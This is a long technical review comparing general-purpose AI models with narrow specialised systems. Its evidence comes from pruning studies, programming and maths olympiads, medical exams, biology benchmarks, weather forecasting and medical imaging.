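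Researchers pretrained a model on unlabelled pictures from a few indoor scenes by having it predict one kind of information about a scene from another, such as the distance to each surface from a colour photograph. They then fine-tuned it on a small set of labelled pictures from other places and tested it in the original scenes, which it had trained on only without labels.

The table shows results for eight real scenes. Segmentation marks which parts of a picture belong to which kind of object, and detection finds objects and draws boxes around them. Both scores are out of 100. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned all the models on the same labelled pictures.

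| Model | Segmentation | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 7.5 | 2.4 |
| CLIP (internet pictures) | 23.2 | 19.8 |
| 4M-21 (internet pictures) | 27.6 | 25.9 |
| DINOv2 (internet pictures) | 30.6 | 23.7 |
| Models designed for each task | 34.8 | 23.6 |
| Pretrained on the test scenes | 34.5 | 31.5 |
| 4M-21, trained further on the test scenes | 36.4 | 35.8 |

The model pretrained on the test scenes beat all three internet-trained generalists, but it also benefited indirectly from internet data. It was trained partly to predict the outputs of CLIP and other networks that had learned from large outside collections, which is a form of distillation. When Singh and colleagues used only camera images, depth readings and simple calculations from them, the model did worse than DINOv2, which other researchers had pretrained on 142 million images. The highest scores in the table come from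 a general model trained further on the scenes. These results are good evidence for specialising a model for one place, but they don't show that a developer can do without broad training.

Data from the test location were still hard to replace. 4M-21 learned from the same kinds of teacher network by almost the same method, but it was trained on about 12 million internet pictures and scored lower than the model trained on data from the test location. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues pretrained models on computer-generated houses. A model pretrained on 3,000 houses similar to the test house did worse in the test house than one pretrained on that house itself.

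They also mixed the test house with others while keeping the model's size and the number of pictures fixed. As they added houses, the model got better in 100 unfamiliar houses and worse in the original one. A company that sells robots would want the improvement in unfamiliar houses, but the owner of a single robot would want to avoid the decline in their own.

### Can one model match every specialist?

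In principle, a model doesn't have to get worse at one task as it learns others. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) divides a language model's loss into two parts. One part is unavoidable, because even someone who knew all the relevant facts couldn't predict every word. The rest, called excess loss, arises when a model treats two situations as the same even though they lead to different text.

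Suppose a model doesn't distinguish a broken wrist from a sprained one. If the two are equally common, its best prediction is to give "fracture" and "sprain" a probability of 0.5 each. Its loss on that word is then 0.69, whereas a model that distinguished them could reach zero.

Suppose a generalist trains on an equal mixture of tasks, with the same distinctions available for every task. Its excess loss on the mixture is then the average of its excess losses on the separate tasks. No model can have a negative excess loss, so if the generalist's average is zero, its excess loss is zero on every task, and it matches every specialist on the specialist's own task. It also beats a specialist on any other task that depends on a distinction the specialist doesn't make.

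The proof is sound, but it starts from a very demanding condition, zero excess, and Dalla Riva doesn't show that training will produce a model that meets it. The calculation also assumes that the model makes the best possible use of every distinction it keeps. Dalla Riva tested parts of the theory on tiny language models, trained on texts such as translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, and says the aim is not to model frontier systems.

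If a model is too small to keep all the distinctions its tasks require, some excess loss is unavoidable. Dalla Riva gives a rule for which distinctions a model should keep when complexity has a price:

keep the distinction if G > β × h

Here G is how much the distinction lowers the average loss when either situation arises, β sets the penalty for complexity, and h measures how evenly split the two situations are. If they are equally common, h is 0.69. Suppose that telling two kinds of fracture apart lowers a radiology model's loss by 0.05, and β is 0.01. The penalty for the distinction is about 0.007, which is less than the gain, so the radiology model should keep it. If radiology is only a tenth of a general model's data, and the distinction matters nowhere else, the average gain falls to 0.005, which is less than the penalty, so the general model should drop it. Radiology would have to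 make up about 14% of the data for the distinction to be worth keeping.

Real training doesn't follow this rule exactly, but other work also suggests that small models do worse when they have to cover many domains. In the model that Nam and colleagues analysed, a network that can learn only a limited number of skills learns the most common ones. Seto and colleagues' formula includes a similar penalty for small models. The limits on model size and data may also explain why Singh and colleagues' model got worse in its original house.

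A model can learn a distinction from a small share of its training data if the distinction matters a great deal. Dalla Riva trained tiny models on program code written in Lisp, a language full of brackets, after removing the brackets from varying amounts of it. The test measured how much lower each model's loss, or prediction error, was on correctly bracketed code than on code with its brackets shuffled. With no brackets in the training data, there was practically no difference. With brackets in a tenth of the code, the difference was 0.46, more than half of the 0.78 reached with brackets in all of it.

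If a general model has dropped a distinction completely, a better prompt won't bring it back. Dalla Riva shows that a prompt can only draw on distinctions that the model's fixed parameters already allow. The model then needs further training or a tool that supplies the missing information.

### Cutting a narrow model out of a general one

A developer whose task needs broad training could train a general model and then prune whatever the task doesn't use. This would be easy if each skill had its own neurons, the units that make up a network. Michaud and colleagues tested this on small networks that had learned two unrelated families of bit tasks. They removed each neuron in turn, measured how much the loss changed on the task they wanted to keep, then pruned the least important neurons first.

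Pruning soon reduced accuracy on the wanted task, though a little retraining restored much of it. Even when they pruned as far as the wanted task allowed, they could often recover part of the unwanted task as well. Some neurons were important to both tasks. The overlap varied a good deal between networks, and in some, pruning removed the unwanted task permanently.

Michaud and colleagues separated the wanted task from the unwanted one more cleanly by training the network further on the wanted task with an added penalty, called a group lasso. For each neuron, the penalty is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. A neuron with weights of 3 and 4 adds 5 to the total, and one with weights of 0.3 and 0.4 adds 0.5. Reducing either neuron's overall size by 0.1 lowers the penalty by 0.1, so the penalty pushes weak neurons toward zero as hard as strong ones. Neurons that don't help with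 the wanted task therefore tend to shrink to almost nothing. After this training, the researchers could prune more neurons, and they couldn't recover the unwanted task at any level of pruning.

They also compared pruning with other ways of making a narrow model. In one test, a network had to recognise only the even digits in a standard collection of handwritten numbers. At a given network size, pruning a larger network generally took fewer examples to reach 97% accuracy than distillation or training from scratch. Pruning was also the only method that reliably reached 97% with fewer than 25 neurons.

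A more realistic test compared three ways to make a model that predicts Python code: pruning Llama-3.2-1B, a small general-purpose language model, and retraining it on Python; training a new model on Python from scratch; and distilling a new model from the larger Llama-3.1-8B. For a given final size and amount of Python data, the pruned models predicted Python best.

The pruned models had an advantage, however, because they kept parameters from Llama's long pretraining while the other models started from random ones. Michaud and colleagues cite earlier work in which pretraining the student greatly improved distillation. Their comparison is useful to a developer who can download a general model for free, but it doesn't show that pruning would still perform best if every model started with the same pretraining.

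Choosing carefully which parts of Llama to prune made little difference after retraining. Carefully pruned models did better at first, but randomly pruned ones caught up. In one comparison, when the carefully pruned model had recovered the original model's loss of about 1.3, the randomly pruned model was at 1.301. Michaud and colleagues conclude that Llama doesn't seem to have separate "Python" and "non-Python" neurons.

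But the method of choosing which parts to remove may also have been poor. Testing the removal of every part was too slow, so the researchers estimated the effects instead. For neurons, the estimates had a correlation of 0.80 with the measured effects. For dimensions of the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer, which they also pruned, the correlation was only 0.05. Choosing those dimensions by estimated effect was probably not much better than choosing them at random.

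Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a more sophisticated method might separate skills better, and that they didn't tune the settings for each language model. They also didn't test the pruned Llama models outside Python. The models were smaller and good at Python, but they may have kept other abilities, or been able to regain them with a little training. This possibility matters most to developers who want to remove dangerous knowledge rather than save compute.

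### Separate skills or one algorithm?

Michaud and colleagues leave open what general ability consists of. A general model may have learned many separate skills, each with its own mechanism. A developer should then, in principle, be able to move the skills for one job into a much smaller model without losing anything that matters. But general ability may come mainly from one algorithm that the model applies to everything. A strong coding model would then need that whole algorithm, and leaving out other subjects would shrink the model much less.

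The experiments so far fit either view. A skill can be spread over thousands of neurons and still be separate from other skills, so the success of random pruning doesn't show which view is right. Nam and colleagues' theory describes separate skills well, but they designed their task to have separate skills. Tu and colleagues' results with a translation model suggest that one skill can survive without most of the others, although the model may have kept the other skills and only stopped reasoning before it answered.

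A more direct test would be to prune a model as far as possible without making it worse at Python, and then see how well it reasons about other subjects after a little retraining. If its reasoning about law or medicine came back, that would suggest a shared algorithm, whereas a permanent loss would suggest separate skills. The answer may depend on the ability, since a model might easily lose facts about Roman history but need the same mechanisms to follow a long argument in any subject.

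## Where do general models beat systems customised by hand?

A developer who can't list the skills a task requires may get better results by using more computation for training than by designing the system by hand. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known argument for this in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay on the history of AI.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit computation are "ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin". He attributes this to the falling cost of computation. Available computing power hardly changes during one research project, so the obvious way to improve a system is to add what people know about the problem. Over a slightly longer period, computing power grows enormously, and methods that can use it overtake the others. Researchers could in principle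 both add knowledge and work on using more computation, but Sutton thinks they rarely do, because time spent on one is lost to the other and because built-in knowledge complicates a system in ways that make extra computation harder to use.

He bases the lesson on four historical observations:

1. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
2. Doing so always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying.
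3. Later, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even hold it back.
4. A breakthrough eventually comes from a rival approach that scales up search or learning.

In 1997 a chess program that relied on massive search, trying out a huge number of possible moves, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. This dismayed researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of chess. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.

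Sutton's claim is about methods, and it applies to narrow and general systems alike. One of his examples of success is the program that beat Kasparov, which could only play chess. A narrow system that learns from a great deal of data can therefore fit the lesson better than a general model surrounded by hand-written rules. The claim also sets no time limit, so if a hand-designed system leads today, Sutton can reply that the long run hasn't arrived. This makes the lesson hard to refute and of limited use to someone who needs a system this year.

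It is also unclear how much design he would allow. He tells researchers not to build in simple ideas about space or symmetry, but he approves of modern vision networks, even though people designed the convolution (sliding the same small filter across a picture) and the few invariances built into them.

### Hand-made strategies at the informatics olympiad

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares hand-made strategies with learned ones on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The contest has six problems worth 100 points each, and a program that solves only part of a problem, called a subtask, earns part of the points. Each contestant may submit up to 50 programs per problem.

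OpenAI's engineers trained o1, a general-purpose reasoning model, further on programming and then designed a strategy for the contest. The resulting system, o1-ioi, wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask and 256 random inputs for testing them. Software grouped the programs that gave identical outputs on every input. It ranked the groups by a learned score and by how often their programs failed tests, using weights that the engineers had tuned on earlier olympiads. It then submitted the top programs, starting with the hardest subtasks.

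At the olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 points, which put it near the middle of the field and below the roughly 360 needed for a gold medal. Fifty programs picked at random from its candidates would have scored 156 on average, so the selection strategy added 57 points.

OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, its next reasoning model, without the strategy. For each problem, the model read the whole text and wrote about 1,000 programs, and the engineers submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to produce. It scored 395.64. During training, o3 had developed a way of checking its own work. When a solution was hard to verify, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared their outputs.

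Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests and rates the participants, gives a more detailed comparison. OpenAI simulated its contests with each system.

| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi: o1 with more training on programming | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, discarding programs that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi with its full strategy | 2214 |
| o3, with no hand-made strategy | 2724 |

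The hand-made strategy added 407 points to o1-ioi's rating, three times as much as the extra training on programming. The next general model beat the whole system by 510 points. This fits Sutton's second and fourth observations.

But o3 had more training than o1-ioi, and the version tested on the olympiad problems had also been trained on more recent data. OpenAI reported no score for o3 with the hand-made strategy, so we don't know whether the strategy would still have helped.

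With o3, OpenAI no longer designed by hand how the model chose what to submit, but the training material still depended on human design. Reinforcement learning on programming needs problems with tests, and people have to supply them, as Cursor did for Composer 2.

### A contest specialist beats the best human

In 2026 a team at Nvidia returned to specialised training and hand-made strategies, and its system outscored every human contestant (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*). The team started from Nemotron-3-Ultra, a general-purpose model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active. They collected 22,000 problems, many from the past two decades of contests. Another general model wrote 477,642 worked solutions, and the team fine-tuned Nemotron on these to produce Ultra-CC.

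The team also designed a strategy called GenCorrect. In each round, the model writes up to 200 programs for a problem, and software selects 10 that differ from one another. The team submits these 10, and the next prompt includes some of the best programs with their scores. Five rounds use up the 50 allowed submissions. On the IOI 2025 problems, where a gold medal required 438.3 points, Ultra-CC scored 304 with a single attempt at each problem and 502 with GenCorrect.

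For IOI 2026 the team switched to a better teacher model, GLM-5.2, and enlarged the last round to 1,000 programs. The system attempted the problems during the contest, before their public release, under the same limits on time, submissions and internet access as the human contestants. It scored 535.4 out of 600, compared with 498.27 for the best human. The run was unofficial, and the organisers didn't supervise it. The system also used up to 760 of Nvidia's GB300 chips at once, so, as the team warns, human and machine didn't have equal resources.

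The changes made for that contest may not have mattered much. In five later runs with the standard form of GenCorrect, the system averaged 521.72 and scored between 495.0 and 545.8, a range that includes the live result.

GenCorrect contains little knowledge of programming, so this result is less of a defeat for Sutton than it looks. The engineers of o1-ioi divided each problem into subtasks, whereas GenCorrect gives the model the whole problem and lets it decide what to work on. Most of the gain over a single attempt comes from search and feedback. To make more attempts in the live contest, the GenCorrect team compressed the model, which lowered its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems by 6.6 percentage points but let each chip generate 3.7 times as many tokens.

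General models remain ahead when each gets one attempt. GLM-5.2, with none of Nvidia's contest training, scored 66.0% of the points on IOI 2025, compared with 59.4% for the version of Ultra-CC trained on GLM-5.2's solutions. Ficek and colleagues report GenCorrect scores only for their own models, so it is unclear how well GLM-5.2 would do with the same strategy. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) suggests that contest training isn't essential for a gold-level score. OpenAI's general model gpt-oss-120b reached that level on IOI 2025 when the researchers used it to generate many programs, grouped them by behaviour and ranked the groups. In the later Nvidia tests, the same model scored only 40.7%, or about 244 points, with single attempts.

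Customisation made a greater difference to a small model. Contest training raised the single-attempt score of Nemotron-3-Nano, which has 3 billion active parameters, from 21.7% to 48.5%. That put it ahead of the uncustomised Nemotron-3-Ultra, which has 18 times as many active parameters and scored 45.5%. Almost all of Nano's improvement came from imitating the larger teacher model's solutions, and reinforcement learning added only the last 1.8 points. Ultra still finished ahead when it was given much lighter training than Nano, so customisation made up for Nano's smaller size only when Ultra had none.

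### From formal proofs to plain language

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), contestants write proofs for six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 Google DeepMind entered two specialised systems, which together solved four problems and scored 28 points. The company's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) notes that gold started at 29 points, which 58 of the 609 human contestants reached.

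The first system, AlphaProof, writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. AlphaProof learned by reinforcement learning on millions of problems that software had translated into formal statements. For the hardest problems, it also generated millions of variants of each one and trained on them, which took days.

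The second system, AlphaGeometry 2, had its own language for geometry. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, report that the original language could express only 66% of the geometry problems set between 2000 and 2024. The designers raised this to 88% by adding ways to describe moving objects and equations between angles or distances, but the system still couldn't attempt the other 12%.

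A year later, two systems that wrote proofs in ordinary language each solved five of the six problems and scored 35. One was an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think, and Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the olympiad's coordinators had graded its proofs. The other was an experimental general-purpose model from OpenAI. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), it worked within the contest's time limits, but former medallists rather than the IMO graded its proofs.

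AlphaProof relied on learning and search on a huge scale, so it was never a good example of what Sutton criticises. The hand-made part that the newer systems dropped was the formal language. Without it they could attempt any problem a person could write down, but they lost the guarantee that a computer had checked the proof. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which describes how to train Nvidia's Nemotron for olympiad mathematics, therefore stresses that a system also needs good ways to check its proofs and choose which one to submit.

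The gold-medal version of Google's Deep Think may have been less general than its name suggests. On a set of difficult proofs in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), it scored 65.7%, while Gemini 2.5 Deep Think scored 37.6%. It also scored 61.1% on problems written specially for the test, so it hadn't simply memorised old contests. Google made both the test and the model, and the scores don't show whether the 28-point gap came from specialised training, longer thinking or something else.

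Other researchers added the checking by hand. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes software that makes a general model criticise and repair its own proofs. In an outside evaluation on the 2025 problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 31.6%, Grok 4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. The paper reports gold-medal results for the same models inside the pipeline. The benefit was much smaller on Google's set of difficult proofs, where a pipeline by the same researchers raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 17.6% to 24.8%. On that test, using the stronger version of Gemini raised the score far more than adding the hand-made procedure did.

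By January 2026 general models had moved on to research questions, starting with easy ones. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro proved several of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. One turned out to be from a 2012 Chinese team selection test. Others were open but minor, and known methods were enough to solve them. Aristotle, a specialised system from the company Harmonic, then rewrote the proofs in Lean. The general model had taken over the search for proofs, and formal language was in use again, now to check them.

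### GPT-4 and the medical specialist

Medicine was an early test of whether a general model could match one trained for a profession. In 2023 Google's Med-PaLM 2 held the record on MedQA, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Google had fine-tuned a general model, PaLM 2, for medicine, and clinicians had written worked examples for its prompts. Some answers took 44 runs of the model.

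Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, tried to beat it with GPT-4 and no fine-tuning. They called their method Medprompt:

1. GPT-4 writes out its reasoning for each question in the training set, and software discards the cases where it reaches the wrong answer.
2. For each new question, software finds the five most similar training questions and puts them into the prompt with GPT-4's reasoning.
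3. GPT-4 answers five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the most common answer wins.

With Medprompt, GPT-4 scored 90.2% on MedQA, compared with 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2. It also did better on seven of eight other medical tests and equalled Med-PaLM 2 on the eighth. In a separate comparison, GPT-4 scored 83.8% when the example reasoning in its prompt was written by clinicians, which was the part of the prompt that took the most expertise, and 86.9% when GPT-4 wrote that reasoning itself.

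But the result depended on the prompting. With five fixed examples and none of the other steps, GPT-4 scored 81.4% on MedQA and was behind Med-PaLM 2 on seven of the nine tests. Medprompt also needs a large set of exam questions with correct answers, which here had been written by medical examiners. Nori and colleagues call the method general-purpose and found a similar improvement in subjects such as law and accounting, but it works in a new subject only if someone has already prepared such a set.

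Med-PaLM 2 and GPT-4 were both large general models that people had adapted, rather than systems built by hand from the ground up. Med-PaLM 2 was adapted through its parameters and GPT-4 through its prompt. Because the underlying models were different, the experiment can't separate the effect of the adaptation from the quality of the base model. It does show that in 2023 a hospital could match the best medical model on exam questions without training anything. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice exams are a poor substitute for medical practice.

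### Intern-S1-Pro and its specialist rival

*Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) comes closer to holding the data constant, because it compares a general-purpose model with a specialist that learned from the same biological data. Shanghai AI Laboratory built the general-purpose model, which has a trillion parameters, 22 billion of them active, and gave it extra training in the sciences.

In *Biology-Instructions*, He, Ren and colleagues (2024) built a specialist version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, called ChatMultiOmics, to answer questions about DNA, RNA and protein sequences. They trained it first on about 4 million unlabelled sequences, then on more than 3 million questions and answers covering 21 tasks, and finally on 8,000 answers with worked explanations.

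Intern-S1-Pro scored higher than the specialist model, ChatMultiOmics, on 17 of the 21 tasks. The difference was most striking in predicting how brightly altered versions of a fluorescent protein glow, where Intern-S1-Pro scored 78.14 and ChatMultiOmics scored 2.57. The score is the rank correlation between predictions and measurements, multiplied by 100, so ChatMultiOmics's predictions were almost uncorrelated with the measurements.

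He and colleagues also list the best result they found in earlier literature for each task, usually from a model designed for that task alone. The table compares these results with those of both models on some of the tasks. The averages in the last row cover all 21.

| Task | Best single-task model | ChatMultiOmics | Intern-S1-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein fluorescence | 69.0 | 2.6 | 78.1 |
| Enzyme function | 88.9 | 19.8 | 72.7 |
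| Finding where genes start | 83.8 | 58.2 | 82.7 |
| Family of non-coding RNA | 85.7 | 63.1 | 34.5 |
| Whether an RNA and a protein interact | 93.2 | 74.3 | 58.5 |
| Average | 69.7 | 39.2 | 52.5 |

The single-task models beat Intern-S1-Pro on 18 of the 21 tasks. Even on fluorescence, a small, simple neural network had scored 69.0, so the well-known gap mostly reflects ChatMultiOmics's failure at that task. The results in the first column come from separate papers, which may not have used exactly the same tests, but the average difference of 17 points is too large to dismiss for that reason.

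The report on Intern-S1-Pro attributes the model's advantage over ChatMultiOmics to its larger size and stronger general reasoning. But the models also differed in training data and compute. Intern-S1-Pro's developers rewrote the biological data in more fluent language. For scientific data in general, they varied the wording of questions and used a strong model to expand bare answers into full chains of reasoning. They also continued its pretraining on 6 trillion tokens of text and images, which takes about 8×10²³ FLOP. He and colleagues trained ChatMultiOmics with about 1,200 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, or roughly 4×10²⁰ FLOP at 30% of peak speed. Even without counting the compute used for their base models, Intern-S1-Pro used about 2,000 times as much compute. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on the rewritten data would show how much of the gain came from the rewriting.

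Without the biological data, general models scored far below the small specialist. GPT-5.2 averaged 10.2 on the same 21 tasks and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 12.0, although Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than Intern-S1-Pro on most of the general tests in the report. Intern-S1-Pro is therefore better evidence for adding specialised data to a large general model than for leaving specialisation out.

High scores on such tasks may also overstate what a model has learned. *Tool-Augmented On-Policy Distillation for LLM Domain Adaptation in Sequence-Based Omics Tasks* (2026) warns that training on long sequences with short answers encourages a model to memorise which answer goes with which sequence, without learning the biology that connects them. It also points to an alternative in which a general model calls specialised biological models as tools and interprets their results.

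### Specialised versions from the large laboratories

The companies that build the largest general models also make specialised versions of them. OpenAI built Codex, an early model for programming, and later o1-ioi. Google built Med-PaLM 2, and DeepSeek reached gold level at the 2025 informatics olympiad with Speciale, a version of its V3.2 model. These companies have more computing power than almost anyone else and still specialise, which suggests that scale alone is not always the most efficient way to improve at a task.

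The specialised models o1-ioi and Med-PaLM 2 didn't keep their lead for long. A later general model overtook o1-ioi within months, and a rival's general model overtook Med-PaLM 2 in the same year Google introduced it. A short lead can still justify fine-tuning a model if it's cheap to do, but spending years on a design for one task is riskier, unless the design captures something that general training doesn't supply.

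Some of the specialised work also goes back into the general models. Nvidia built its contest system from a "teacher" version of Nemotron-3-Ultra rather than the finished model. It had trained the teacher by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and had already used it to distil reasoning skills into the general model.

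## Where do narrow systems still perform better?

General models overtook specialists in contests and exams that consist of written questions and answers. Narrow systems have kept their lead for longer in fields whose data are measurements, such as protein sequences, air pressure and the temperature of electrical equipment. In some of these fields the general competitor is a language model like GPT-5, and in others it is only a model that covers more of the same field.

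### Proteins and DNA

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of AI research, lists among its main findings that smaller models are outperforming larger ones in molecular biology. For example, MSA Pairformer, a protein model with 111 million parameters, beat the previous leaders on the ProteinGym test. GPN-Star, a DNA model with 200 million parameters, beat one with 40 billion.

MSA Pairformer can be small because it looks up information that single-sequence protein models have to memorise. Like AlphaFold 2, it reads an alignment of related sequences. Suppose amino acids 40 and 90 touch in the folded protein, and one has a positive charge and the other a negative one. In some relatives the charges are swapped. A model that reads 500 relatives can detect that positions 40 and 90 change together. A model that reads only one sequence has to have learned this pattern in pretraining,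 along with the patterns for every other protein family, and storing them takes parameters.

In 2021 *MSA Transformer* described an alignment model with 100 million parameters that outperformed protein language models with 650 million. Single-sequence models later outperformed the alignment models. In *Scaling down protein language modeling with MSA Pairformer*, Akiyama, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute this to two weaknesses of the older alignment models, which used so much memory that they could process only a limited number of related sequences, and which averaged over those sequences. MSA Pairformer uses less memory and gives more weight to the sequences most relevant to each protein. They report that it predicts which amino acids touch better than any earlier model not trained on known structures.

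*MSA-based pLMs encode evolutionary distance but don’t reliably exploit it*, an audit from the biology company Arcadia Science, found that the learned weights follow evolutionary distance, but that a plain average of the relatives often predicts contacts better. The gain therefore seems to come mostly from other parts of the design, including the alignment itself. A protein with few known relatives would benefit less.

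Larger protein models are worse for some purposes. Biologists use these models to predict fitness, meaning how well a protein still works after a mutation, by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the new and original amino acids. Hou (2026) reports that the 650-million- and 3-billion-parameter versions of ESM2 do this better than the 15-billion version. In another family, xTrimoPGLM, the 3-billion version does better than the 10-billion one.

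*Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (2025) offers an explanation for why larger protein models can be worse at predicting the effects of mutations. If a model gives the original amino acid a probability of 0.5, one substitute 0.2 and another 0.01, the second substitute looks much more harmful than the first. A larger model tends to give the whole original sequence a higher probability. In the extreme case, it gives almost no probability to any substitute, so harmless and harmful mutations look alike. Predictions are best when the model gives the original sequence a moderate probability.

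A small model also takes much less compute to train. In *No Generation without Representation*, Eris (2026) trained Proust, a model with 309 million parameters, on 33 billion tokens in 40 hours of chip time on Nvidia's B200. That is about 6×10¹⁹ FLOP by the usual formula. Proust's predictions on the ProteinGym benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.39 with laboratory measurements, which is competitive with models that took 50 to 200 times as much compute. This correlation is still modest, so a biologist would need to test the predictions in the laboratory.

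All these models, large and small, handle only biological sequences, so the results are good evidence that a well-chosen input can replace parameters but weaker evidence about how narrow models compare with general-purpose ones. The comparison with Intern-S1-Pro addresses that question more directly. Models designed for a single task beat it on 18 of 21 biological tasks. Some protein tools are becoming broader. RFdiffusion3, which the University of Washington released in December 2025, does work that used to need several specialised models, according to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026).

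### Weather

A conventional forecast starts from current observations and uses the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change. An AI weather model instead learns how the atmosphere changes from records of past weather. Its developers give it the state of the atmosphere at one moment, have it predict the state some hours later, and adjust it to bring its prediction closer to the recorded state. To forecast further ahead, the model uses its own prediction as the next input.

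The records are mostly reanalyses, such as the European archive ERA5. A reanalysis reconstructs past weather on a regular grid by combining old observations with a physical forecasting model. AI weather models therefore depend heavily on the kind of simulation they compete with. Stanford HAI attributes the field's rapid progress to decades of this data and to dense satellite archives.

Once trained, these models are very fast. FourCastNet 3, from Nvidia and two research partners, covers the globe with a quarter-degree grid of about a million points. It produces a 60-day forecast in under four minutes on one GPU, 8 to 60 times faster than earlier approaches. WeatherNext 2, Google DeepMind's successor to GenCast, generates hundreds of possible outcomes in under a minute on a single chip. Forecasters can use these outcomes to estimate probabilities. For example, if a storm reaches a city in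 60 of 300 outcomes, the estimated chance is about 20%.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts can check every forecast against the weather that followed, so its operational use of AI models is evidence that they are accurate. But Stanford HAI notes that average scores are least informative about extreme events, where mistakes do the most harm. AI has also made less progress with climate than with weather, because a warmer climate decades from now will produce conditions not found in past weather records.

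### Medical images

In medical imaging, the newest comparisons distinguish between whether the finished system should be narrow and whether its pretraining should be. Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues (2025) studied the second question at an eye department in Zürich in *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* For each of four diagnostic tasks, they fine-tuned RETFound models, which have 303 million parameters and had been pretrained on retinal images by other researchers, and smaller networks pretrained on ImageNet's ordinary photographs. The table compares the most accurate version of RETFound with the most accurate network of 27 to 29 million parameters.

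| Task | Images | Best small network | RETFound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight categories in cross-sectional scans | 24,000 | 97.96% | 97.29% |
| Diabetic macular oedema | 2,264 | 99.24% | 99.06% |
| Glaucoma | 114,381 | 93.19% | 92.57% |
| Severity of diabetic retinopathy | 143,669 | 69.61% | 71.15% |

Isztl and colleagues conclude that retinal pretraining is worthwhile only for diabetic retinopathy, where the grades differ subtly and some are rare. On the other three tasks, the small networks did at least as well with a tenth of the parameters. Pretraining of some kind helped on all four tasks. On average, pretrained networks beat those without pretraining by 5 points on the cross-sectional scans and by 18 on retinopathy.

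The leading models score close together. For macular oedema, a gap of 0.18 points would amount to four images even if the researchers had tested on all 2,264. They also reported each model's best accuracy during training, measured on the same images they used to compare the models, which tends to inflate all the scores. On the F1 score, which here gives rare categories as much weight as common ones, RETFound leads on glaucoma by 2 points and falls slightly behind on retinopathy, so the two exceptions swap places.

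The small networks also had an architecture that, unlike RETFound's, examines an image at several scales. A fairer test of retinal pretraining is to compare RETFound with DINOv2, a general image model with a more similar design. RETFound beat the 87-million-parameter DINOv2 on all four tasks, by 0.2 points on the two easiest and 2.4 on retinopathy. But RETFound is more than three times as large, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the retinal images either.

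In a second study, *V-REX*, Elsner, McNally and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write one kind of report, a description of an animal X-ray. They used 15 million pairs of images and text and did most of the training on a single H100. They compared the system with OpenAI's o3 and with PaliGemma, a general 3-billion-parameter model from Google that they fine-tuned on their data. The F1 score here rises when a report includes the findings that a veterinarian listed and falls when it adds others.

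| Model | Parameters trained | Days on one H100 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, no further training | – | – | 0.20 |
| PaliGemma with LoRA | 3.3 million | 5 | 0.13 |
| PaliGemma, full fine-tuning | 3 billion | 5 | 0.38 |
| V-REX, light | 504 million | 5 | 0.38 |
| V-REX, light | 504 million | 7 | 0.39 |
| V-REX, big | 925 million | 600 | 0.40 |

After five days, V-REX had only tied with the fully fine-tuned general model, although Elsner and colleagues present the results as a victory for training from scratch. V-REX also had a head start, because the part that interprets the image had already trained on veterinary data. The LoRA result is a poor test of the method because, if a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, as Thinking Machines assumed, 3.3 million parameters have room for less than half a bit per training report. The only large general model in the comparison, o3, also extracted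 the findings from which the researchers calculated every score, including its own.

The case for V-REX is stronger when it comes to the compute needed to write a report. Its vocabulary consists of words and phrases from veterinary reports, so an average report takes 31 tokens, compared with 106 using the tokeniser of a recent GPT model. If PaliGemma splits text about as finely as GPT does, V-REX needs a third as many tokens and uses a sixth as many parameters per token, so it needs roughly a twentieth of the compute. Elsner and colleagues add that writing fewer tokens leaves fewer chances for error. At a 2% error rate per token, 20 tokens are all correct 67% of the time and 10 tokens 82% of the time. This assumes the error rate stays the same when each token contains more text, which seems optimistic.

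An optional method for keeping the text faithful to the image roughly doubles V-REX's compute, to about a tenth of PaliGemma's. For every token, the model runs once with the X-ray and once without it:

adjusted probability = P(with image) + s × [P(with image) − P(without image)]

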